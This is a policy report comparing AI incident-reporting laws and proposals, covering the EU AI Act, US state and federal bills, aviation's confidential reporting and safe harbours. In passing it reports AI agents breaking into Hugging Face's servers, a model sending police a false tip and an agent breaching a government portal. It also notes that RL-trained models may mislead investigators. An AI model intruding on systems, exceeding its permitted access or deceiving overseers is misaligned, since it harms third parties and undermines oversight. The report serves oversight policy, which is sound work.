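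During this duty's first year, the Commission could not fine providers for breaching it. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's start dates, shows that the chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101. That article lets the Commission fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it applied only from 2 August 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before that power took effect. The Commission might still be able to fine OpenAI for shortcomings in its disclosure that continued into August, but that argument is untested.

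For high-risk systems, the reporting deadline depends on the harm. Sidhu and colleagues list two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for anything else. The Commission's form allows for an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, so a provider doesn't have to finish its investigation before it first reports.

It is hard to say whether this duty is in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed three sections of the Act, including the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, this was because technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

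But the reporting duty, Article 73, is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date, 2 August 2026, still applies wherever the Act sets no other. Read literally, the Act therefore already requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. In practice, the duty does not yet apply to any system, because the rules that make a system legally high-risk have not started. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the delayed rules when the EU institutions reached their provisional deal.

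The Omnibus confirms that if a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new rules start, it can keep selling that system without additional obligations as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A credit-scoring tool launched in autumn 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk regime for years.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to a national authority. The same applies to high-risk AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Some systems are exempt from this change and stay with national supervisors, including certain systems provided by banks. For the systems it oversees, the AI Office can fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including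 provisions that the Act's ordinary list of fines omits. The maximum fine is the same as for model providers. For the developer with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### China and other countries

China's duty is older than any of these and works as a form of content control. Under a regulation that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services must give users a way to report problems and must themselves report "illegal content" to the government, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They must act promptly, but the regulation sets no deadline in days. Penalties come mainly from China's existing cybersecurity and data laws. The duty would not cover an agent that broke into another company's servers but produced no illegal content. In July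 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

Binding rules are still rare elsewhere. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They looked for provisions in four areas, including serious incident reporting. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as guidance and national strategies.

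Where reporting duties existed, governments had mostly borrowed them from older regimes. They applied to the companies those regimes already covered, which were usually using AI rather than building the models. For example, a bank might have to report a failed AI tool to a financial regulator, while the company that trained the underlying model did not have to report to anyone.

A second survey had a similar result. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

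### The federal position

No US federal law specifically covers AI incidents, but some general laws can apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and federal laws add duties in industries such as health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its systems.

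Under these laws, the duty to report depends on an incident's consequences. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaks, no investor is affected and no consumer is harmed. The four-day rule also leaves the timing partly to the company, since the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. Anthropic, which filed for a public offering in October 2026, would come under this rule once it is listed.

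In June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to fill this gap. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), drawing on a Reuters story, reports that the AI Incident Reporting Act would require companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering an incident. The department would have to inform Congress of the most serious cases within 48 hours. The bill covers models that try to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, unauthorised access to model weights, and incidents involving potential biological, nuclear or cyber threats, among others. It would probably have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it would cover stolen weights even if nobody was hurt.

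Moran kept the bill narrow, hoping it would attract support from both parties and move faster than broader AI legislation. A wider draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, also included reports to the Commerce Department. As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

After the visa applications, the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and it has since started work on a process for doing so. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a way for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published their voluntary guidance on control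 incidents, which has separate channels for sharing information with the agencies.

Developers therefore have a White House instruction to report immediately, with no published definition or penalty, and more careful guidance that is voluntary. The instruction also doesn't specify when the reporting period starts. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police within days, or perhaps two weeks, of detecting the tip. That might count as prompt if the period starts at detection, but it plainly doesn't if the period starts in July.

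### Evidence from data-breach laws

The AI laws are too new, and have produced too few known reports, for anyone to measure their effect. The closest comparison is data-breach laws, which American states adopted one by one over about 15 years. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023), the legal scholar Aniket Kesari used those staggered dates as a natural experiment. He compared the rate at which people reported identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission in each state that adopted a rule with the rate in a weighted mix of other states. He chose the mix to match the adopting state's trend before the rule.

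Laws that made companies report data breaches to a state regulator cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that only made companies tell their customers had little effect, and laws that required notice even of low-risk breaches seemed to make things slightly worse.

The first result is encouraging for the AI laws, which rely almost entirely on reports to a regulator. A plausible explanation is that companies invest more in security when they know a regulator will learn of their failures, and frontier developers could respond the same way. The third result is a reason for caution about requiring a formal report of every near miss, although a confidential report to a government engineer is quite different from a notice that alarms thousands of customers.

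The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI incident reporting. Breach laws cover a huge number of companies, and identity theft is common enough to count. There are few frontier developers, and the harms that lawmakers fear most from them are rare or have never happened, so a similar study of SB 53 would have almost no data to compare. State regulators also had a fairly clear idea of what a breach was. If a law's definition of an incident excludes nearly everything that goes wrong, companies have little reason to change their behaviour.

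Governments can also get incident reports without a mandate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems, which are largely voluntary for such events. AI developers may be less willing to report, because reporting a runaway agent usually means admitting a mistake, which is rarely true when a pilot reports a bird strike.

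### Cost, conflict and companies below the thresholds

Critics of reporting laws worry about the cost, especially for smaller companies. California's legislators made several concessions to opponents before passing SB 53, according to the State Assembly's analysis, *SB 53*. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

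Filing reports looks inexpensive, since a company that has suffered a critical safety incident will be investigating it anyway and a short statement adds little work. Detecting incidents costs more because it requires logs, monitoring software and people to read the alerts. SB 53's reporting section doesn't require any of this. That keeps compliance cheap, but it also means the section would not have shortened the two months in which nobody at Anthropic noticed the Philadelphia tip. A broader definition of a reportable incident would cost more, but the added cost would be a better reason to limit what companies must report than to have no duty at all.

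A second objection is that companies will have to follow many different rules. Suppose a listed developer's agent steals hospital records and a patient is injured as a result. The developer might have to report to California within 15 days, to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, to the AI Office without undue delay and to investors within four business days. It might also have to notify the people whose records the agent took. Supporters of a single federal standard want it to replace at least the state rules. Opponents reply that overriding the states before Congress has passed strong rules of its own would reduce oversight.

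Each state law already offers a compromise by letting a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's own. Officials must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. In California and New York, a developer that chooses this option and fails to meet the federal standard breaks state law. In principle, this could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against a developer that had opted into it. New York, unlike California, also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report.

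Moran's seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than New York's 72 hours, so California could accept it while New York refused. Both states would also have to decide whether to accept seven days for emergencies, which they require to be reported within 24 hours. The states are unlikely to accept the three agencies' October guidance for now, because sharing information under it is voluntary.

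The thresholds are harder to defend, because a model trained with less computing power can still be dangerous, and a company with fewer staff may be worse at noticing when something goes wrong. Under the state laws, a developer has no duty to report if all its models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California and Illinois encourage reports about smaller models, but only from companies that have also trained a frontier model. Schwab and colleagues note that outside estimates put both Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below the threshold.

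California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and had little revenue would break the law if it hid an incident, but neither state's penalty section would let the attorney general fine it. This protects small companies from ruinous fines, but a fine scaled to revenue, as in the EU, would do the same without removing the penalty.

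New York has the most room to adapt its reporting rules. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the state's office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, including information from after an incident. California's legislators, by contrast, removed a power to adjust parts of SB 53 by regulation. However, New York's office can only implement the existing law, which covers frontier models.

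The three state laws leave out most companies that use AI to make decisions about people. A tenant-screening company that has never trained a frontier model doesn't have to report under any of them, even if it mistakes many applicants for other people. The EU's high-risk rules have no revenue threshold and will cover some tools of this kind. But like the state laws, they apply to incidents one at a time. Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report.

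## Confidential reporting and protection from punishment

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer switches off a network filter to speed up a test, which lets an AI agent reach another company's server. Other developers would learn the most if the developer admitted in its report that someone switched the filter off. But that admission would also help a regulator fine the developer, or the other company sue it, so the developer's lawyers would probably prefer a vaguer account.

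*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, reviews nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes a conflict between using incident reports to learn and using them to hold people accountable. Learning depends on people admitting mistakes, often their own, while accountability requires names and consequences. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, because the choices that help with one goal tend to hinder the other. For example, anonymity encourages frank reports but prevents investigators from asking the reporter follow-up questions.

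The framework compares reporting systems by seven design choices. The table applies it to American aviation's voluntary system, the type commentators most often suggest copying for AI, and to California's SB 53. The California entries are an interpretation.

| Design choice | Aviation Safety Reporting System | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone involved in aviation, to NASA | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services |
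| Type of incident (safety, security or rights) | Safety | Safety and security |
| How close to harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Known to the state but not the public |
| What follows | Safety alerts and a public database | An anonymised annual summary |

### How aviation's system works

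The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975, according to *AC 00-46F* (2021), the FAA circular that now governs it. That August, the FAA agreed to have NASA run the reporting system. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as saying that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting" the programme. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish pilots. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes prefer not to collect reports that might make them look bad, and an outside agency has less reason to worry about this.

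Anyone can file a report. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, most reports come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high, but no other aircraft is nearby. The pilot reports the mistake to NASA. Analysts, who include retired controllers and current pilots, study the report and remove details that could identify anyone. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name and returns it as proof of filing. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot.

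The FAA might still hear about the climb from a controller, open a case and find that the pilot broke a rule. The pilot can then avoid the penalty by showing the stamped form. *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm article (Shackelford), stresses that the waiver does not remove the finding.

According to NASA, the waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and does not call the pilot's competence into question. The pilot must also have filed a report within 10 days of the event and have had no violations in the previous five years. The short deadline encourages pilots to report before they know whether anyone else noticed. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

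NASA uses the other reports to send alerts to whoever can fix a problem. It also puts the anonymised accounts in a public database, though NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify them. The system has received over 2.3 million reports, and AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) put that year's alerts at about 243, or roughly one for every 400 reports. The system therefore needs many reports, and enough experts to read them, to produce a few warnings.

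The number of reports can't show whether flying has become safer. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation that runs a reporting programme for charter operators, finds that protection from enforcement leads crews to disclose more, including their own errors. It considers the data useful for showing where risk is concentrated but not for measuring how much it has changed. When reports to the programme fell in 2025, the foundation could not tell whether crews had made fewer mistakes or had just filed less often.

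### Why the railway version struggled

The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme for near misses, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, and also asked NASA to run it. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined by 2022. Wei and Heim attribute the failure to a lack of industry support. Some companies joined but later left because they thought the programme was ineffective.

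A neutral agency and a promise of confidentiality were therefore not enough. One difference is that pilots can report to NASA without their airline's approval, and they benefit personally from doing so. In the rail programme, the railroad had to join first, and its managers might see little benefit in that. Low membership may also have made the programme less useful to its members by leaving them fewer near misses to learn from. The FAA, by contrast, had involved pilots, airlines and others early in the design of its system.

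### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary reporting systems would transfer easily to AI, partly because AI companies have almost no labour unions. The FAA runs one of these systems, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in partnership with unions. NASA's system doesn't depend on unions in the same way, so their absence might not matter much by itself. But it offers pilots relief from a government penalty they would otherwise face personally. An AI engineer has no licence to lose, and the state reporting laws fine companies rather than their staff. The engineer is more likely to fear being fired, which a regulator's waiver would not prevent.

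AI developers may also have less of a shared interest in safety than airlines do. A crash can put passengers off flying with any airline, but a developer whose agent escapes may just lose customers to a competitor. Wei and Heim expect competition to discourage voluntary reports. This could change if developers expect one company's accident to bring new rules for all of them. Anthropic's visa applications led to roughly this when the White House responded by telling every developer to disclose its incidents.

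Aviation is also a single industry. NASA's analysts can specialise in aircraft, airports and air traffic control, whereas a general-purpose model might give one person bad medical advice and leak another's bank records, and few analysts would understand both kinds of incident. The problem is smaller for near misses inside frontier developers, because they run similar tests on similar systems.

An AI incident may be hard to explain without data about the model and its training, which developers have been reluctant to share. A pilot, by contrast, can describe an altitude error in a page without revealing any of the airline's secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of 23 experts to work out what a report about an attack on an AI agent should contain, including the agent's memory, the tools it used and how much autonomy it had. The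 experts also worried that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. A database of successful attacks on AI agents would be much more useful to criminals than a database of altitude errors.

Confidentiality is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of a test could identify the company even with names removed. Thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft, so removing a name and a few details usually hides who made a report.

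A narrower version could still work, such as a confidential channel for staff at frontier developers to report near misses in training and internal tests. It would need to protect them from their employers as well as the government. Of the agencies already involved, NIST's position is most like NASA's, because it doesn't regulate AI companies. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which would receive compulsory incident reports under Nathaniel Moran's bill, so staff might reasonably doubt that the two kinds of report would stay separate.

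### Combining a duty with protection

Voluntary reporting systems work best for individuals, and companies may need more pressure to report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, come from device manufacturers that have to file them.

The European Union's aviation rule, Regulation 376/2014, combines compulsory reporting with protection for people who report. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and some other staff must report specified safety events within 72 hours. Their employer must then notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of a reportable event. Staff can report anything else they think is dangerous through a separate voluntary channel.

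In return, governments may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach of the rules if they learned of it only from a report, and employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report. Neither protection applies to wilful misconduct, or to someone who severely disregards an obvious risk and seriously fails in their professional duty. National criminal law still applies. Each country must keep personal details out of its national database and appoint a body to hear complaints from staff whose employers retaliate against them.

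This approach, which the regulation calls "just culture", allows punishment for some errors but not others. If it applied to the engineer who switched off the filter, the developer would have to report the event, and the engineer could describe the mistake without being punished for it, unless the danger had been obvious. However, the rule is designed mainly to protect individuals, and the AI reporting laws place their duties on companies.

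### The argument for a safe harbour

A safe harbour for developers would promise not to punish them for what they report about themselves. (The term also covers promises to outside testers, which raise different issues.) The argument for it is based on the fact that developers often know about a failure first. A developer's logs may contain the only evidence that a model got round a restriction, although if an agent breaks into another company's servers, that company may notice on its own.

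The argument also holds only if an honest report can hurt the company that files it, which seems true. California can fine a large developer for not following its own published safety framework, and an honest account of a failed test could supply the evidence. The same account could also help someone who sues the developer.

The case for a safe harbour assumes that fear of punishment makes developers report late or leave things out. There is good evidence of this for individuals. In studies cited by Wei and Heim, fear of being identified and punished is one of the main reasons people don't report, and the fear persists even in anonymous systems. The evidence on companies is less direct. When federal rules on what carmakers had to hand over were unclear, some carmakers gave investigators confusing answers or denied that defects existed. One later recalled vehicles for the same problem investigators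 had identified. But the vague rules were partly to blame, and clearer ones might have helped without any safe harbour.

The argument's weakest claim is that a safe harbour would remove enough fear to change what companies do. The state laws' fines are too small to frighten a large developer into silence, so promising to waive them is unlikely to make it more candid. Also blocking private lawsuits would matter more to the developer, but it could leave victims without compensation. And an American state can't promise that customers will stay or that the European Commission won't impose its own fine.

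Finally, waiving penalties is justified only if what the industry learns outweighs the deterrence the government gives up. Aniket Kesari's study of data-breach laws gives reason to doubt that it does. A duty to report may have made companies that hold personal data more careful. If it has the same effect on AI developers, waiving penalties could remove part of that benefit. The case for waiving penalties is stronger for near misses, which leave no victim to compensate and usually less to punish. Wei and Heim report a consensus in the research that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for them.

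#### Negligence, lawsuits and secrecy

One objection is that a safe harbour would protect careless companies. Aviation deals with this by excluding deliberate violations, accidents and crimes, but it is harder to tell whether a company's failure was inadvertent. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, OpenAI reportedly decided to let training continue despite unusual communications. The company's lawyer could call this an honest misjudgement, while a victim's lawyer could say that the company ignored a warning.

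Companies would also have an incentive to exploit loose wording. Kesari found that when state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A safe harbour for AI would need similarly careful drafting, and it should not excuse a developer from fixing the problem.

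Courts might still obtain the reports, because an agency's promise not to use a report doesn't bind a judge in someone else's lawsuit. The state laws' exemptions from public-records requests don't necessarily prevent this either. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the purpose of incident reporting remains undefined, and that reports could help to reproduce an incident, support an audit or establish who is liable. A company that doesn't know how its report will be used has good reason to be cautious about reporting.

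NASA reduces the risk by not keeping the reporter's name. That wouldn't help much when the company is easy to identify, so AI developers would probably need protection in a statute. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 already provides such protection for cyberattack reports. It keeps the required reports, and documents created solely to prepare them, out of court proceedings, but it doesn't protect ordinary business records. A similar rule for AI would let a victim's lawyers seek the logs of what an agent did, but not the developer's report to the government about why it happened.

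The third worry is that developers with a confidential channel might stop publishing their own accounts of incidents, which would keep the public ignorant. Aviation avoids this partly by publishing the anonymised reports and partly by investigating accidents separately and in public. AI reporting could make the same division, keeping near misses that stayed inside a company confidential and making incidents that affected outsiders public. The people affected by an incident need to be told about it, even if the public is not. For example, confidentiality should never have been a reason for OpenAI to delay telling the Australian government about the breach of the government's Medicare portal.

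### The GovAI and Defense Department proposals

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. It would combine them with compulsory reporting of near misses, independent investigation of the most serious events, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that the fixes were made. This approach is closer to the European aviation rule than to NASA's voluntary system, because a developer could not avoid scrutiny by not reporting.

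A pilot scheme makes sense because there is little evidence about companies. It could compare how soon developers report an incident after detecting it, with and without protection. It could also measure how many incidents the government first hears about from someone else, such as a hacked company. A rise in reports would be harder to interpret, since developers could be reporting more openly or having more failures.

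The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the annual defence bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, contains a more detailed proposal. It would create a central Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Its broad definition of an incident includes near misses and any case in which a system operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits.

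Military personnel, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected process. A designated official would decide whether each case needed a response locally, from the programme concerned or across the whole department. In the most serious cases, the department would need a written plan to correct the problem and would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. From 2027 to 2031, Congress would receive annual reports on trends.

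The protection has a significant gap because it only stops the department from punishing someone "on the basis of that report alone". In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein considers this weaker than contractors may hope for. If a contractor reported a flaw, the department could presumably confirm it with its own tests and cancel the contract because of the results. Buyers need to be able to reject dangerous systems, but a contractor would consider the risk of losing the contract before reporting a flaw. Wiley Rein also suggests that companies might become more reluctant to show the department unfinished models.

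The text also prohibits retaliation only "by the Department", so it would not itself stop a contractor from firing an engineer who reported a problem against the company's wishes. The same department would receive the reports, buy the systems and decide whether to keep using them. The FAA avoided this kind of overlap by bringing in NASA.

The defence bill that the House committee approved in June included the programme, according to MeriTalk. The full House passed the bill on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The two chambers were still reconciling their versions in October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

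A separate Senate bill would instead make reporting mandatory for companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities, worrying model behaviour and incidents such as stolen model weights, and certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given was still accurate. Congress could pass both measures, but the House text protects only reports made through its own process, so a contractor that reported an incident under the Senate bill might have to report it again through the House process to gain any protection.

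## Reports from the public and the choice of audit targets

A developer can report only what it knows about, and much of the harm from AI happens to people it never deals with. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip they had not asked for, and Anthropic was slow to notice. People harmed by a decision tool often have no dealings with its maker either. The maker of a tenant-screening tool, for example, sells it to landlords, not to the applicants it screens.

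Harm can also come through a product that another company has built on a developer's model. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) points out that companies adapting a general-purpose model can unintentionally weaken its safety features. The original developer may notice if the product runs through its own servers. It probably won't if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, the victims would probably know before the model's developer did.

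Other errors are spread too thinly for any one customer to notice. If a tenant-screening tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 500, a landlord with 50 applicants a year will on average see one such error a decade, and probably won't recognise it.

Other industries get useful information by taking reports from more groups of people. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the federal database and added detail to another 7% that others had also filed. In a hospital emergency department, clinicians identified most new incidents, but reports from patients and their families helped find others.

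### Proposals for open channels

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining three reporting channels in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Organisations would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could voluntarily report others, and citizens, journalists and watchdogs could submit reports through a simple public channel.

Mandatory, voluntary and public reporting supplement one another because each misses something. A mandate covers only the companies and incidents named in the law. Voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. Members of the public can report only what they can see. To make the reports comparable, CSET wants one federal authority to set minimum requirements, which each agency could adapt to its own sector.

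*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a purely voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably run by NIST. The hub would accept reports from companies, researchers, civil society groups and the public. It would use the OECD's definitions and cover hazards as well as incidents. The form would require very little information but let people add much more. Staff could follow up on credible threats and pass reports to other agencies. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

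Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto made the case again in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, this time explicitly including people harmed by AI among those who could report. One example in the memo is a tenant-screening company that agreed to pay more than $2 million and change its system after a lawsuit accused it of discriminating against Black and Hispanic applicants.

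Companies may be more willing to report incidents to NIST because it has no regulatory power, but a rejected tenant needs the hub to pass the complaint to an agency that can act on it. The proposal allows NIST to share reports with the Federal Trade Commission, but tries to minimise retribution against organisations that report themselves. A company named in someone else's complaint has no claim to that protection, so the hub would need different rules for self-reports and for complaints made by others.

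Gailmard and colleagues prefer to extend existing reporting systems where possible. A hospital would report a faulty AI device through the Food and Drug Administration's channels, and a pilot would report a faulty cockpit tool to NASA. Reports would reach people who know the field, and companies would not have to file twice. This approach would do less for people harmed by uses of AI that no agency tracks, which is the best argument for a central hub.

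In a memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that a law based on the computing power used in training can't account for agents, whose risks depend on how independently they act, which tools they have and where people use them. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that deploy the models, because developers of open-weight models can't see most incidents. That would bring in many small businesses, so the low-cost reporting infrastructure they also recommend would be very important. They also warn that models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) have incentives to mislead investigators. If so, a victim's account is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the model's own account of its actions.

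New York's RAISE Act requires the state to give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The law defines these incidents so narrowly that wrongly rejecting a tenant would not count as one.

### What Congress has done

Congress has not created the hub. The closest it came in 2024 was a bill directing NIST to support voluntary tracking of AI incidents. The House Science Committee approved the bill that September, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024), and Jay Obernolte, a co-sponsor, promised to fight for time on the House floor. The bill saw no further action after the committee's vote, according to Congress Docket's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024).

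A 2026 successor bill replaced "Incident" in the title with "Flaw". The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not any harm follows, so it is close to a hazard. For incidents, NIST would only convene experts and interest groups to consider a voluntary process and assess whether tracking would be worth the cost.

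The bill names companies, academics and civil society groups among those who might share information, but not individual members of the public. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, an announcement from the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of the bill's sponsors, presents the programme as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities. A screening company could use it to report that its software matches names badly, but people the software had confused with strangers might have no way to report what happened to them.

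The House Science Committee approved the bill in June. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### From complaint to inspection

American drug and device regulation shows how a government can use reports to choose what to inspect. Drug manufacturers must report harmful reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. For medical devices, the duty also covers importers and facilities such as hospitals. Manufacturers file most of the device reports, so an AI reporting system that relied only on the public would lack the equivalent of the FDA's main source of device reports.

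The next step is to find an unusual cluster. Drug safety analysts often compare proportions of reports rather than totals, because popular products attract more reports. Suppose 6% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 2% of the reports about all other drugs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of three, which would justify a closer look.

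The same calculation would work for tenant screening. If 30% of complaints about one tool concern mistaken identity, compared with 5% for its competitors, the ratio is six. An analyst can work this out without knowing how many people each tool has screened. The ratio can mislead, though, because fixing all the tool's other faults would increase mistaken identity's share of the remaining complaints and make the tool look worse.

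A cluster of reports about a product is a reason to examine it. Raji and colleagues describe how the FDA flags products for further inspection after repeated complaints. For AI, they suggest that a regulator could hire outside auditors to examine systems that people have repeatedly reported, or offer them bounties for finding faults in those systems.

The best evidence that complaints identify the right targets comes from nursing homes. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis in which complaints about a home predicted how it performed at later inspections. This is encouraging for AI because both poor care and bad algorithms can be hard for a regulator to observe from outside. However, the analysis covered complaints that officials had already investigated, and raw complaints might predict less well. Complaints about AI may also be less informative, because a rejected applicant sees only the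 decision, while nursing home residents and their families see the care every day.

Reports are more useful when they come from people with good information. Americans are much more likely to pay the tax they owe on income that a bank or employer also reports to the government. For screening tools, the equivalent might be a tenants' organisation or legal aid office that sees many rejections and can compare them.

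### Who complains

Relying on complaints favours people who are used to complaining. Raji and colleagues cite research that found residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems such as broken streets to 311, the telephone and online service that many American cities use for such reports. If the same is true of AI, a regulator that relied on complaints would neglect some of the people whom biased systems are most likely to harm.

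Researchers have found similar gaps in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for financial products, but its early complaints seemed, if anything, to come more often from minority neighbourhoods. Because the pattern varies, a regulator should measure who is reporting rather than apply a standard correction. Raji and colleagues also recommend actively seeking reports from minority groups.

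Many people don't know that an algorithm was involved in a decision about them. Companies could tell them and say where to report problems, as "How am I driving?" stickers on lorries do. But people stop paying attention when there are too many notices, as happened with privacy pop-ups in Europe. A notice sent only with a rejection, with a link to the complaint form, would probably work better than one on every web page that uses AI.

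Publicity also distorts the number of reports. After a newspaper covers one false match, other applicants may report errors they would otherwise have put down to bad luck, so reports can rise even if the tool has not become worse. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct for this in a study of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Recorded incidents surged in 2023, but after adjusting for public interest, measured by web searches, and for the availability of deepfake software, they placed the turning point in March 2022. The adjustment is rough because they estimated availability from how many users had bookmarked the software on a code-sharing site.

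### When more complaints mean less harm

Even unbiased complaints would not give a rate of harm, because regulators rarely know how many times people have used a system. Suppose two tenant-screening tools have the following records, but the regulator can see only the complaints.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 400 | 60 |
| Applicants screened | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrongly rejected applicants who complain | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
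| Applicants wrongly rejected | 4,000 | 1,200 |
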